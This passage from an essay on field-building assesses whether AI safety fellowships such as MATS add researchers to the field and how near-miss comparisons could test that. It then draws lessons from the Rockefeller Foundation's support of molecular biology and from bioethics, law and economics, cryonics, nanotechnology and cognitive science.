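If the required work would take the original 10,000 people ten years, 10,500 people would finish it in about nine and a half. But in that shorter time, the 1,500 safety researchers would do about 14,300 years of work, compared with 10,000 without the programme. On these assumptions, a programme helps if it adds more than one safety researcher for every ten capabilities researchers.

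The known programmes do much better than that. The 2024 survey found 56 people in alignment and one in capabilities, or three if late replies are counted. In MATS's later career data, about eight alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities. If 80% are in safety, about 10% would be in capabilities, well above the survey's figure. Clay estimated that 4.5% of people across the nine fellowships worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams, or roughly one for every 18 in AI safety.

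The assumptions are easier to dispute than the numbers. One exceptional engineer might speed up a company so much that ten average safety researchers couldn't offset it. Governments would also lose the six months, which they may need to pass laws. Some research called safety work also makes AI systems more useful, so companies sell and develop them faster. Ryan Kidd, who helps lead MATS, acknowledges serious disagreement about whether training models on human feedback, a widely used method, has been good or bad for safety.

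The objection may be stronger for the companies' own programmes. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists five tracks, including machine-learning systems and performance, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Companies need both kinds of expertise to build more capable models. Anthropic has not published what fellows from each track do afterwards.

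On present evidence, the ratio argument is a fairly good defence of the independent programmes. But it compares the jobs that alumni hold, and a fellowship isn't responsible for jobs they would have taken without it.

### Would they have come anyway?

Programmes choose people who are already committed to AI safety. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) checked what 17 programmes had published to see how they dealt with this selection effect. None had compared its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had chosen its measures of success before a programme began. ML4Good, which runs short training courses and was not among the 17, later published its own impact assessment and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next course.

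The limited evidence comes from asking participants. MATS asked its fellows in the winter of 2023–24 what they would otherwise have been doing. About 24% said they would have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% said they would have done alignment research with one, so more than a third expected to be working on the subject anyway. Another 21% would have been at a technology company doing something else. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. MATS did not report the two answers separately, so the figure doesn't show how many respondents chose "probably", the stronger answer.

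Thomas-Walters puts most weight on another answer from the same survey, in which 30% of alumni said they would have come without a stipend. She thinks people that motivated would probably have entered alignment research without help. This is plausible, but the answer shows only that the money was not decisive for them. They might still have needed the mentor, and they answered after learning how useful the programme was.

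Kidd replied that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety careers sooner, and does not expect that every placement would otherwise never have happened. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Starting people sooner has some value, especially to those who think powerful AI is only a few years away, but it adds much less to a field's long-term size than recruiting people who would never have joined. If 100 people each start a year early, the field gains 100 years of research, while ten people who would otherwise never have joined and who stay for 30 years add 300.

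Thomas-Walters points out that even a fellow who would not have entered AI safety without the fellowship may have taken a post that someone equally good would have filled. The evidence on this is mixed. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a set of 25 interviews with career-changers and people who hire or match candidates, reports that one organisation received 670 applications for a single post and that another regularly found at least 20 people per round who seemed qualified. But the interviewees also described posts that stayed empty for months.

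A shortage of supervisors could explain both. Żurek reports that John Teichman of MATS interviewed hiring managers and concluded that a lack of experienced researchers makes organisations extremely selective, because they need recruits who can work without much supervision. If so, a junior fellow who gets a job has often taken it from another capable junior. Fellows who become mentors or start organisations are more likely to enlarge the field, since they create places for others. One alumnus told MATS that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". The 10% of MATS alumni who have co-founded start-ups may therefore be better evidence of field-building than the 80% who stay in the field, although some founders would presumably have started something anyway.

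### A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place

Jacob and Lefgren compared NIH applicants just above and just below the funding line, and Thomas-Walters proposes a similar comparison for AI safety. Programmes already have scores and contact details for the people they rejected. Researchers could use public sources such as LinkedIn to find out who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, and who had published. They would need consent or another legal basis for using the applications.

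The closest thing to such a study so far is a spot check by BlueDot Impact, which runs AI Safety Fundamentals. After its March 2024 alignment course, it looked again at a few of the applicants it had rejected. *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* concluded that BlueDot Impact had probably missed some good participants. This suggests that accepted and rejected applicants overlap in quality, but it does not show what happened to those who were rejected.

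At MATS, the most useful cut-off to study would be the one between the lowest-ranked people who got offers and the highest-ranked people on the waiting list. The earlier cut-off, which decided which applicants reached the mentors, would be of little use because mentors hardly ever ranked anyone who had only just passed it, so applicants on either side had almost no chance of a place.

Luck probably largely determines the order of applicants near that line, as the method requires. In MATS's analysis, information from the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows in three successive programmes. These figures cover only people who got in, and would probably be higher if mentors had also rated the weakest applicants. But the applicants near the line span a similarly narrow range of ability.

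Sample size is a bigger obstacle. If each group has *n* people and a share *p* of them typically stay in the field, the smallest difference that a study would have an 80% chance of detecting is about

2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) ÷ n).

MATS had 63 people on its waiting list in summer 2026. If about 60% of people stay, a study comparing them with 63 people who got offers could reliably detect only a difference of 24 percentage points or more. It would probably not detect an increase from 60% to 70%, though a fellowship with that effect would be well worth running. Ten times as many people would lower the threshold to about 8 points. Thomas-Walters recommends combining data from several programmes for this reason.

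MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of its summer 2026 applicants, or 26%, had applied before. Other rejected applicants would have joined different fellowships. Suppose that 75% of people just above the line are in the field later, compared with 60% of those just below, but that 40% of the second group found a fellowship elsewhere. If everyone above the line took their place, the share who did a fellowship differs by 60 percentage points between the groups, and the estimated effect of a fellowship is 15 ÷ 0.60, or 25 percentage points. This assumes that the other fellowships are about equally good. Without that correction, the study would measure the value of getting into MATS compared with the next best programme.

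An 18-month follow-up is long enough to see who has entered the field, but a five-year one would show whether the fellowship had enlarged the field or only brought people in sooner. Suppose the share working in the field were 20 percentage points higher among fellows than near-misses after 18 months, but equal after five years. The programme would then have helped people enter sooner without adding anyone permanently. A five-year study could also record who pays each person, whether they have a lasting post and whether they supervise anyone. It should count people working on capabilities too, because comparing fellows with near-misses would answer the critics better than any ratio based on alumni alone.

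In a discussion of the audit, Kidd objected mainly to a reader's suggestion that MATS should give out some places by lottery. Kidd said that mentors insist on choosing their own fellows, that weaker choices would waste mentors' time, and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. The delay affects any follow-up, but the other two objections do not apply to a study of past applicants, because it would not change how fellows are selected. Researchers doing such a study should publish their definitions and methods before seeing the data, so that no programme can quietly drop an unfavourable result, and whoever classifies the applicants' careers should not know who got a place.

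A harder problem is that a few fellows may account for most of a programme's value. A manager at a programme with about 15 places could learn how much it helped the fifteenth person but not how much it helped the best three. Thomas-Walters replies that the best applicants are the most likely to succeed without a fellowship, so the programme may make the least difference to them. Neither side has data. A funder could use the near-miss study to decide whether to pay for more places, which is the decision most funders face, but not to decide whether a programme should exist.

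MATS seems to accept that it needs better evidence. In September 2026 it advertised for an analyst to measure the effect of adding one more fellow or mentor, and MATS's *Impact Analyst* (2026) describes its current understanding of its impact as "more qualitative than it should be". If MATS still has the applications for its first programme, in the winter of 2021–22, it could get its first five-year results in early 2027 by following up the people it turned down.

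## The Rockefeller Foundation and molecular biology

The first MATS fellows finished less than five years ago, which is too soon to know what kind of field they will leave behind. From 1933 to 1951, the Rockefeller Foundation supported the research that became molecular biology, and historians have had decades to debate the result. Molecular biology explains living things by the structure of large molecules such as proteins and DNA. Warren Weaver, who ran the Foundation's natural sciences division, named the field in 1938, and his admirers credit him with creating it.

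### From buildings to projects

Weaver inherited the Rockefeller charities' preference for funding buildings and endowments. Between 1913 and 1933, the charities had spent $45 million on the natural and medical sciences, nearly all of it in these two forms.

According to Kohler, who worked from the Foundation's archives, the fear of dictating to scientists that had shaped the National Research Council fellowships also shaped this policy. If the money went to whole universities, people outside the Foundation would decide what to study. In 1916 the Foundation's leaders had turned down a request for $50,000 in research grants to individuals.

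During the 1920s the universities outgrew this policy. By 1927 eight private universities had endowments of $20 million to $69 million. Raymond Fosdick, John D. Rockefeller Jr.'s lawyer, wrote that Rockefeller money "on a quantitative basis could scarcely affect the situation one way or another". Fosdick reorganised the charities into a single foundation in 1928. According to Kohler, the new Foundation changed policy by putting research ahead of teaching, supporting individuals instead of institutions, and paying for specific projects.

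The officers took a few years to put this into practice. From 1929 to 1932, research grants to individuals came to $368,000, or 3% of the $11.9 million the Foundation spent on the natural sciences.

Weaver's first plan, in the autumn of 1932, covered the earth and atmosphere, genetics, psychology, probability theory and more. But the Depression reduced the Foundation's investment income from 6.59% of book value in 1929 to 4.21% in 1933. Max Mason, the Foundation's president, cut most of the plan, and the trustees dropped earth science in 1934. That left the use of mathematics, physics and chemistry to study "vital processes". Kohler thinks the cuts gave the programme the focus that people now admire, because they removed subjects that would probably have distracted Weaver.

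Weaver had wanted to combine large grants to institutions, small grants to individuals and something in between, but the shortage also meant that for a time he could rely only on the middle option. These "project grants" typically paid about $6,700 a year for three years. They usually helped researchers apply a physical technique to a biological problem, often with a physicist or chemist working alongside a biologist. By the end of 1934 Weaver had chosen 39 projects. At the typical rate they would have cost about $780,000 in all, a tenth of the Foundation's capital spending on the natural sciences between 1929 and 1932.

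### How Weaver chose people and subjects

At first Weaver relied on outside committees, but as he learned more biology he increasingly chose projects himself. According to a history by the Rockefeller Archive Center, he and his staff used the earlier Rockefeller boards' contacts to find researchers who crossed disciplines, then persuaded them to work on biology. Two of his officers worked from Paris and visited European laboratories.

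They were looking for new instruments as well as people. The ultracentrifuge, which Theodor Svedberg was developing in Uppsala, spun solutions fast enough to separate large molecules by size. Chemists had begun to use isotopes, unusually heavy or radioactive versions of ordinary atoms, to follow a substance through the body. In X-ray crystallography, researchers worked out a molecule's structure from how it scattered X-rays.

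Fellowships helped to spread these techniques. Rheinberger (2012) points out in *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* that only a few laboratories could build and run such instruments in the 1930s and 1940s, so anyone who wanted to learn to use one had to visit one of them. The Foundation paid for young European scientists to spend a year in a leading laboratory in America or elsewhere in Europe.

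Weaver limited his spending on nutrition because government agencies and drug companies already supported it. He was content to leave experimental embryology small because it was healthy and not yet ready for the new techniques. He favored biochemistry, genetics and cell physiology because they had good laboratories, a supply of recruits and a record of success, and because he expected physical methods to produce striking results in them quickly.

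If the work went well, he could pay for more of it. The Foundation supported George Beadle's early genetics research with Boris Ephrussi and, in the early 1940s, Beadle's work with Edward Tatum on how genes control the chemistry of cells.

Simon Flexner, who directed the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, objected in 1934 that scientists would take up the favoured subjects to get grants, whether or not the work interested them. Fosdick partly agreed. He wrote that plenty of institutions would "develop a zeal" for a subject if a foundation announced an interest in it, but he trusted the officers to choose carefully. People who come to a subject for the money may still leave when it runs out, as many scientists who took NIH's targeted grants reportedly did.

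In 1951 Weaver proposed moving the Foundation's money to agriculture. Government and industry were starting to fund molecular biology on a larger scale, and the Rockefeller Archive Center describes Weaver as the architect of the Foundation's exit from the field. *Science Spawned by Foundations*, a short history from CSPO, an American science-policy centre, describes federal money as displacing the Foundation's against Weaver's wishes. Both accounts could be true, since he may have disliked the government's dominance and still thought it pointless to compete.

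### Fifteen Nobel laureates out of eighteen

Eric Gilliam, who writes the research-history blog FreakTakes, calls Weaver the greatest scientific grant funder of all time and recommends him as a model to new donors from AI companies. Gilliam says Weaver put about 80% of his division's budget into molecular biology for about two decades, although many of the key experiments in the first five years failed or barely worked. Fifteen of the 18 people who won Nobel Prizes for molecular biology by 1965 had received Foundation money before winning, on average about two decades earlier.

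Kohler's evidence fits poorly with Gilliam's summary of the method as specialising in "an extremely young field" with almost no diversification. Of Weaver's first 39 projects, 16 were in biochemistry and biophysics, 10 in physiology and embryology, 6 in genetics and 7 on hormones and nutrition. He concentrated on one way of doing biology but spread the money across several subjects, most of them well established. The 80% figure seems to include nearly all of this as molecular biology, along with later work on photosynthesis, vitamins and radiation therapy for cancer.

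Biophysics was closer to the kind of field Gilliam has in mind, and Weaver decided against building it. In 1938 he called it "an orphan subject" in which able young physicists hesitated to specialise because they had little chance of a permanent job. Kohler explains that building the field required new professorships, laboratories and systematic recruitment, which the Foundation was unwilling to take on. Weaver suggested biophysics to a newer foundation as a subject for donors with faith and patience.

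The Nobel count shows that 15 of 18 laureates had Foundation money, but a funder would also want to know what share of grantees did outstanding work. Gilliam's essay gives no total for the biologists the Foundation supported, and Kohler counts projects only up to 1934. If Weaver had kept starting about 20 projects a year until 1951, he would have backed roughly 350. Fifteen laureates would then be about one for every 23 projects, which would still be an excellent record but much less startling than 15 out of 18.

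It also matters how many comparable scientists had Foundation money. Suppose the Foundation was no better than chance at picking future laureates from among the leading researchers in these subjects. The expected number of laureates with grants would be

18 × share of leading researchers whom the Foundation funded.

| Share of leading researchers funded | Expected laureates with grants | Chance of 15 or more |
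|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 0.4% |
| 70% | 12.6 | 16% |
| 80% | 14.4 | 50% |

Fifteen out of 18 could hardly be luck if the Foundation funded half of them, but it is about what one would expect if the Foundation funded four in five. Nobody has published the true share, but it was probably high. CSPO calls the Foundation "the Main Event in basic biology" before the war, and biologists in the 1930s had few other places to ask for a grant. Part of the Nobel record may therefore reflect the Foundation's share of the available funding.

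The Foundation did not fund three of the 18, and it shared the credit for some important scientists outside the count. Max Delbrück and Salvador Luria, who made viruses that infect bacteria a central subject of the field, won their Nobel Prize in 1969, after the count ends. Rheinberger lists Delbrück as a Rockefeller fellow and Luria as a Guggenheim fellow. A scientist could have several funders over 20 years, and each funder could claim the prize as its own success.

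Weaver's own choices are a fairer test of his judgement, because he made them before the results were known. In 1936 he named nine researchers or collaborators whose work best showed the programme's deeper influence. Two of them, August Krogh and Niels Bohr, had won Nobel Prizes in the early 1920s. Three of the other seven, George de Hevesy, Robert Robinson and Linus Pauling, won later, which is a remarkable proportion. But few of these researchers were unknowns whom Weaver had discovered, and the Foundation had given Pauling a grant in 1930, two years before Weaver arrived.

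The Nobel prizes won by scientists Weaver funded suggest that he chose well, but they don't show that his funding changed what those scientists achieved. A funder that chose superb scientists and made no difference to any of them would have much the same Nobel record, since most would have found money elsewhere and done similar work. The long gap before the prizes shows that the Foundation chose people early, but a three-year grant in 1936 may have had little to do with a discovery in 1953. In an extreme case, Philanthropy Roundtable lists Otto Warburg among laureates with Rockefeller support, but the money for his institute came in 1930 and he won his prize in 1931 for work he had already done.

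A better test would compare Weaver's grantees with similar scientists who missed out on grants for reasons unrelated to their work. The budget crisis of 1933–34 might provide some of these scientists, because the Foundation suspended its scattered small grants to individuals. If the people who lost those grants did just as well as Weaver's grantees over the next 20 years, the case for a large effect would be much weaker. A historian could probably identify many of them from the officers' diaries in the Foundation's archive.

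### Did the Foundation create a discipline?

In 1982 the historian Pnina Abir-Am challenged the standard account on different grounds. She argued that even if the Foundation's grants made a difference to individual scientists, they did not create molecular biology as a discipline. The best summary of the dispute that followed is García Deister's Spanish-language *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (2011).

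Abir-Am accepted that the Foundation was one of the steadiest sources of money between 1930 and 1960, and that it sped up the use of molecular methods. But she dated molecular biology as a discipline to the 1960s and thought the Foundation's contribution to it was more apparent than real. In her view, the Foundation's policy transferred techniques from physics and chemistry to biology, which she called the "colonisation" of biology by physics. Its officers picked scientists who were also good managers and paid them to apply physical tools to biological problems, because this promised quick progress. A biologist could learn to use an ultracentrifuge without joining a new community.

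Four historians published replies in 1984. Edward Yoxen doubted that the transfer of techniques was so central. He thought the programme had also tried to select the problems and experimental systems that biologists worked on, and to change what they accepted as an explanation. John Fuerst likewise argued that physics had helped define molecular biology's problems as well as supplying its tools. Robert Olby wrote about Weaver's support for Pauling and William Astbury, an X-ray crystallographer in Leeds. Ditta Bartels discussed whether the policy had succeeded.

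Astbury's work is good evidence for the other side. *The Molecular Revolution in Biology* (Olby, 1990) describes how Astbury began with keratin, the protein of wool, and went on to nucleic acids, the family of molecules that includes DNA. His laboratory took the first X-ray photographs of nucleic acids. He noticed that their units were spaced almost exactly like those of a protein, and guessed that this match might explain how genes are copied. The explanation was wrong, but in the 1930s he was already using a physical technique to study one of the main questions of molecular biology.

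Abir-Am answered that Yoxen and Fuerst had confused the Foundation's philosophy with its practice. Its officers may have believed that physics and chemistry would eventually explain life, but they gave much more weight to the transfer of techniques when choosing projects. She also thought one funder's policy was too simple an explanation for a whole discipline, because laboratories, institutions and scientific culture all had to change.

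This reply is persuasive about the discipline as a whole, though it doesn't rule out a large influence on particular people such as Astbury. Some of the disagreement is also about what "molecular biology" means, and Olby distinguishes two conceptions of it. Weaver's, in 1938, was broad and centred on instruments that could reveal ever finer details of living cells. The one that took over in the 1950s was narrower and concerned how DNA stores, copies and passes on genetic information. Weaver clearly promoted the broad conception, but whether he also founded the narrower one depends on how much it owed to his.

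Olby doubts whether even the later field was fully a discipline. Its *Journal of Molecular Biology*, first published in 1959, was a publisher's idea, and he found that the field had no societies or international congresses of its own. His judgment seems too strict, since European governments and scientists had created the European Molecular Biology Organization in the 1960s. But the field's boundaries were unclear. One biochemist described molecular biologists as biochemists "practising without a licence". Francis Crick, who worked out the structure of DNA with James Watson in 1953, said he called himself a molecular biologist because he was tired of telling clergymen who asked that he was a mixture of four kinds of scientist.

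The argument over the word matters less to a funder than whether researchers could find jobs, train successors and judge one another's work. Molecular biologists could do all three by the late 1960s, whatever their departments were called.

### A problem that was on nobody's list

García Deister thinks Abir-Am should have questioned more of the standard account. That account also assumes that the Foundation paid scientists to solve biology's fundamental problems, including how cells control their genes, and Abir-Am and her critics largely didn't question this.

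García Deister tests it on the best-known early solution. Some bacteria make the enzymes for digesting lactose, the sugar in milk, only when lactose is present. François Jacob and Jacques Monod of the Pasteur Institute in Paris explained this in 1961. One gene produces a repressor, which attaches to the DNA and stops the cell from using the genes for the enzymes. Lactose disables the repressor, so the cell starts making the enzymes. A group of genes controlled together in this way is called an operon.

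Jacob and Monod came to the question they answered while working on separate problems. Monod, on the institute's ground floor, was studying how bacteria start to make enzymes, while Jacob, in the attic, was studying viruses that lie dormant inside bacteria. Gene regulation became a problem that molecular methods could tackle only after they realised, in the late 1950s, that their results might come from the same mechanism. Pauling had not included it among the great problems of biology he set out in 1945, when he and Beadle asked the Foundation to support a 15-year programme costing $6 million.

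The Foundation still helped, providing equipment to the Pasteur Institute in the mid-1950s, when Monod was building up his department there. This also shows that its withdrawal after 1951 was gradual. García Deister concludes that the Foundation contributed by moving tools and people between laboratories. Kohler's later work supports this, since he found that Weaver cared less about solving particular problems than about helping people who worked across disciplines.

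The Paris case suggests that a funder can help a young field without knowing its most important questions. A prize for solving the problems on Pauling's list would not have rewarded the discovery of the operon. But one case cannot show how the Foundation worked everywhere, and Yoxen could reply that the Foundation had encouraged research on proteins and genes in general, which includes the work on the operon.

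### What the Foundation wanted from biology

In *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993), the historian Lily Kay credits the Foundation with far more influence than Abir-Am does, and is critical of how it used that influence. She argues that molecular biology grew through systematic efforts by leading scientists and their sponsors, who wanted to direct biology towards a shared vision of science and society.

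In a report of February 1934, Weaver asked whether genetics could become so advanced that "we can hope to breed, in the future, superior men". He hoped that science would bring sex under rational control and "rationalize human behavior". The programme of those years included research on hormones and sex, and Weaver ran it jointly with the Foundation's medical division, which was mainly interested in psychiatry.

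It is hard to tell how far these aims affected the research. Weaver was writing for trustees who wanted socially useful results during the Depression, and one of them thought much of the Foundation's money should go into studying crime. Kohler believes the link with psychiatry gave Weaver's basic research "administrative shelter" while it was vulnerable. Weaver was rather relieved when the Foundation moved hormones and sex research to the medical division in 1937, and he turned to chemistry. He probably chose some of the language to win over the trustees, but he wrote it with fervour, and a funder's aims can influence which subjects get money even if the scientists don't share them.

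Kay and Gilliam both think Weaver had a great deal of power, but they disagree about whether that was good. If Abir-Am is right that the Foundation mainly passed on techniques, it deserves less of both Gilliam's praise and Kay's criticism.

In 1934 Flexner suspected that the officers, "captivated by their own notions", might have imposed their ideas on individual laboratories. The second criterion of durability, several independent sources of money, is partly meant to stop a dominant funder from doing this. Molecular biology did not clearly meet that criterion until governments began funding it.

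### Who paid for the permanent posts

Private foundations were the main funders of biological research in the United States until the Second World War ended in 1945. García Deister cites the historian Susan Wright's finding that government grants with specific objectives then reduced the foundations to a minor role.

European governments made molecular biology a matter of national policy around 1960. Rheinberger records that all the major European countries set up research institutes for it over the next decade. In France, Charles de Gaulle's government created a new research agency after 1958, and Monod and his colleagues advised it on molecular biology. British scientists were leaving for the United States, so John Kendrew, who had worked out the structure of the protein myoglobin, persuaded the government's science advisers to study the problem. Their 1968 report called for more money,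 new centres of excellence and changes to university teaching.

These are the permanent posts and training described in the third criterion, and project grants of $6,700 a year could not have paid for them. The Foundation did help produce some of the discoveries and people that made governments interested. According to CSPO, the Foundation was the main early funder of the Cambridge laboratory where Watson and Crick later worked. But governments spent much more on many kinds of science after the war, so molecular biology might well have got its institutes without the Foundation.

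Politics also influenced where the field's founders worked. Rheinberger's list of them includes many who left Europe or moved within it as fascism spread, among them Delbrück, Luria and Max Perutz, who went from Vienna to Cambridge. The Foundation helped many refugees settle in new laboratories, which may have been one of its most valuable contributions, but no field-builder could have planned for the supply of talent that made it possible.

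The Foundation may have had a more lasting influence on how governments funded research. Physics Today's *A postwar guide to winning a science grant* describes the private foundations' practices as an influential model for later funders. In 1945 the geographer Isaiah Bowman drew up the first plan for an American national science foundation. Kohler calls the plan "a virtual replica" of the Rockefeller Foundation. Vannevar Bush, who had directed wartime research, ignored most of Bowman's plan, but he too preferred grants to the contracts his own agency had used.

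### What both sides can accept

Abir-Am and Gilliam both credit the Foundation with bringing physical techniques into biology sooner. It paid to build several of the first ultracentrifuges in the United States. Kohler describes a new generation of biochemists in the late 1930s, many of them from Weaver's programme, who could use isotopes and the ultracentrifuge and knew both organic chemistry and physiology. Some of this would have happened without Weaver, because chemists had been turning to biology throughout the 1920s and the idea of rebuilding biology on physics and chemistry was already common.

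Most grants probably changed less than that. In the same 1936 report that named his nine best examples, Weaver admitted that a considerable part of the money had added to the quantity of research without significantly changing its nature or quality. He had more reason than anyone to claim success. The programme was only three years old, though, and later grants may have done better. A funder that follows his method should expect to pay for a lot of ordinary research as well as the few projects that take a subject in a new direction.

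Both sides can also agree that the work outlasted the Foundation's support. Molecular biology meets the fifth criterion more clearly than DNA nanotechnology does, because discoveries continued after its main early patron moved on. However, the field never had to manage on less money, because governments with far larger budgets were already funding it when Weaver turned to agriculture. Nobody knows what would have happened to his grantees if he had left in 1938.

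## Fields that lost their first funder, and fields that never took hold

The success of molecular biology can't show which of Weaver's methods made the difference, because funders whose fields failed may have used the same methods. Luke Muehlhauser's study for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) covered a wider range of outcomes. Open Philanthropy was considering how to support the small field of research on risks from advanced AI.

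Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) draws its cases from histories of philanthropy, colleagues' suggestions and his own knowledge. He chose mainly fields that resembled AI risk research as Open Philanthropy saw it in mid-2016 and that had helpful histories to read. Historians write more about fields that mattered, so this selection probably favoured successes, which weakens his main conclusion that the obvious methods, such as fellowships, conferences, courses and professorships, often work. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly but the other fields quickly, and he warns that his impressions of the others are more likely to be wrong.

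### Bioethics and the demand for ethicists

Bioethics deals with moral questions in medicine, such as when doctors may switch off a ventilator. Until the 1960s, American doctors mostly settled these questions themselves. Then came heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated. Most doctors regarded ethical questions as a distraction from practising medicine, so theologians and philosophers began to work on them full-time.

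Donors gave bioethics researchers places to work. The Hastings Center, founded in 1969, got its funding from the Rockefeller Foundation, two individual donors and the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency. It hired researchers, invited visiting scholars and started what became the field's leading journal. The Kennedy Foundation funded the Kennedy Institute of Ethics in 1971, and within three years the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Muehlhauser puts the early funding at $10–20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s.

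The demand for bioethicists came from hospitals. In 1976 a court allowed the removal of a ventilator from Karen Quinlan, a young woman who was not expected to regain consciousness, and a few hospitals set up ethics committees to advise on such cases. In a 1983 survey, 4.3% of hospitals had one. A presidential commission then published a model law for setting up these committees, and by 1985, 60% of hospitals had one.

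Medical schools changed almost as quickly. In 1972 none of the 94 American schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, and 15 taught no ethics at all. By 1984, 84% required a course during the first two years.

The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, traces this demand to the American Medical Association's decision to leave ethics to each doctor's own judgement from 1903 until the 1970s. When judges and officials wanted an authority to consult, organised medicine could not provide one. European medical societies had kept their authority, and the Dutch society negotiated rules on euthanasia with the legal authorities without involving bioethicists in any major decision.

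New technology was just as disruptive in Europe, so it can't by itself explain why bioethics grew so fast in America. But the comparison doesn't show how much of that growth came from demand and how much from donations, because Europe may also have lacked donors like the Kennedys.

The donors had a large influence on who was ready to serve as experts when the demand arrived, and on what those experts taught. Tom Beauchamp of the Kennedy Institute was the main author of the Belmont Report, which set out principles for research on human subjects. Teachers of the new medical ethics courses used the textbook he wrote with James Childress, because publishers had produced no others while no school required the subject. But commissions, hospitals and medical schools created most of the lasting work.

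Muehlhauser thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without its early donors, but he isn't sure. The sociologists Renée Fox and Judith Swazey think it would probably have been "stillborn" without foundations and federal agencies, so they give private donors only part of the credit.

### Law schools that copied one another

Law and economics, which studies how legal rules affect people's incentives, began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. Henry Manne, a law professor, spread it by organising economics seminars for law professors and judges. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one. He also raised money for fellowships that supported economics students through law school, and 16 of the 33 fellows found academic posts.

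In the 1980s the John M. Olin Foundation began paying for programmes at elite law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools felt they had to keep up. Olin and other conservative foundations spent at least $4.45 million on such programmes between 1985 and 1989.

Law and economics is the clearest case here of a field that outlasted its funder's planned closure. The Olin Foundation, which funded the field, had always intended to spend all its money, and it closed in 2005. In a 2008 history, the political scientist Steven Teles judged law and economics the most successful intellectual movement in American law of the previous 30 years. The law schools already had professorships, so Olin only had to persuade them to appoint people from a new subject.

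Law and economics also had advantages that a funder couldn't easily reproduce. Its early researchers found important results quickly, because hardly anyone had applied economics to whole areas of law. One scholar recalled getting tenure for pointing out that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. The field's conclusions appealed to some wealthy donors. Muehlhauser thinks appeal to wealthy donors may be the main reason for the success of neoliberalism, the free-market movement from which several of the field's founders came.

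### Two quarrels with established scientists

Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology never took hold. By the mid-2010s, after half a century, cryonics companies had frozen only about 250 people. Eric Drexler set out his proposal for molecular nanotechnology in a 1986 book for general readers. He proposed tiny machines that would bond atoms together in almost any stable pattern. Snodin and Kinniment counted the field as a failure, under the name "atomically precise manufacturing".

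Muehlhauser noticed that cryonics and nanotechnology had made similar mistakes. Advocates of both wrote for the general public before they had done much technical work. They were also dismissive of the scientists closest to their subject, whom a new field would normally recruit. For cryonics these were cryobiologists, who study living things at low temperatures, and for nanotechnology they were chemists.

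The established scientists objected that ideas with no convincing evidence were getting more attention than their own work. Some also suspected, wrongly, that the publicity had brought in a lot of money. In nanotechnology, the best-known critic was the Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley, who debated Drexler in *Chemical and Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley argued that a machine couldn't place individual atoms because its "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky. Drexler replied that his design didn't use such fingers, and that enzymes already build molecules precisely.

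The cryonicist Mike Darwin describes something closer to persecution. He says cryobiologists publicly called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. By his account, a professional society also changed its rules to keep cryonicists out, its members threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, and cryobiologists urged California's funeral regulator to investigate. Muehlhauser warns that Darwin may be biased, and a cryobiologist would presumably describe some of these actions as protecting the public from false hope.

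A 2003 law made the US government's nanotechnology programme permanent, but the money went mainly to chemistry and materials science. Drexler was largely left out, and his supporters resented it.

It's hard to say how much the quarrels mattered. If nobody can revive a frozen person or build Drexler's machines, politer advocates would not have saved either field. Muehlhauser accepts that doubts about feasibility might entirely explain the slow growth. DNA nanotechnology, which also aimed to build structures from molecules, had an early experimental result and could be presented as ordinary biophysics. But its founder, Seeman, may have avoided a quarrel because his idea worked, in which case the comparison is little evidence that tact helps a field grow.

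Donors kept both fields going for decades, which shows the limits of patient funding. A donor can pay a small group to continue indefinitely without persuading anyone else to join it.

### Cognitive science without a common core

Cognitive science produced plenty of research but may not have become the field its founders wanted. In the late 1970s the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation began a programme to unite psychology, linguistics, philosophy, anthropology, neuroscience and computer science in the study of the mind. The foundation ended the programme in the 1980s.

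In *What happened to cognitive science?*, Núñez, Allen and colleagues (2019) tested whether the disciplines had integrated into one field. They used two measures based on publications and two based on institutions, including the departments of researchers who published in the journal *Cognitive Science*. They concluded that psychology had largely absorbed the field, and that universities disagreed strikingly about what a cognitive science student should learn.

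Eleven commentaries followed, and several objected to the standard more than to the data. Gentner (2019), in *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, rejects the idea that the field needed a single theory. Bender (2019) also defends the field's diversity. McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019) say the criteria misrepresent a field that is thriving in research and education, and Schunn (2019) calls the verdict premature. *Missing the Forest for the Trees* accepts that the account may be accurate, but argues that cognitive science is healthy, though it didn't follow the path its founders expected.

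In *For the Sciences They Are A-Changin'*, Núñez and colleagues replied that their critics had missed the difference between several disciplines studying the same subject side by side and a single coherent field. They think cognitive science has never become such a field.

Both sides could be right, because a community can last without becoming a unified discipline. Cognitive science still has a society, journals and degree programmes more than 30 years after Sloan's programme ended. It is weak on shared standards, the fourth criterion of durability. Its scope also seems to have narrowed. In 1993 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, and Craig Kaplan included intelligence in animals and computers in their definition of the subject, whereas the Cognitive Science Society now describes its goal as understanding the human mind.

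Psychology departments probably helped the field survive and helped narrow it. They could employ people who studied the mind, but they had little reason to hire anthropologists or computer scientists. A funder that relies on existing departments to employ researchers should expect those departments to shape the field.

None of this shows how much Sloan's money achieved. Researchers had begun to treat thinking as a kind of computation in the 1950s, and some version of cognitive science would have existed without the programme.

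### Nuclear security after MacArthur

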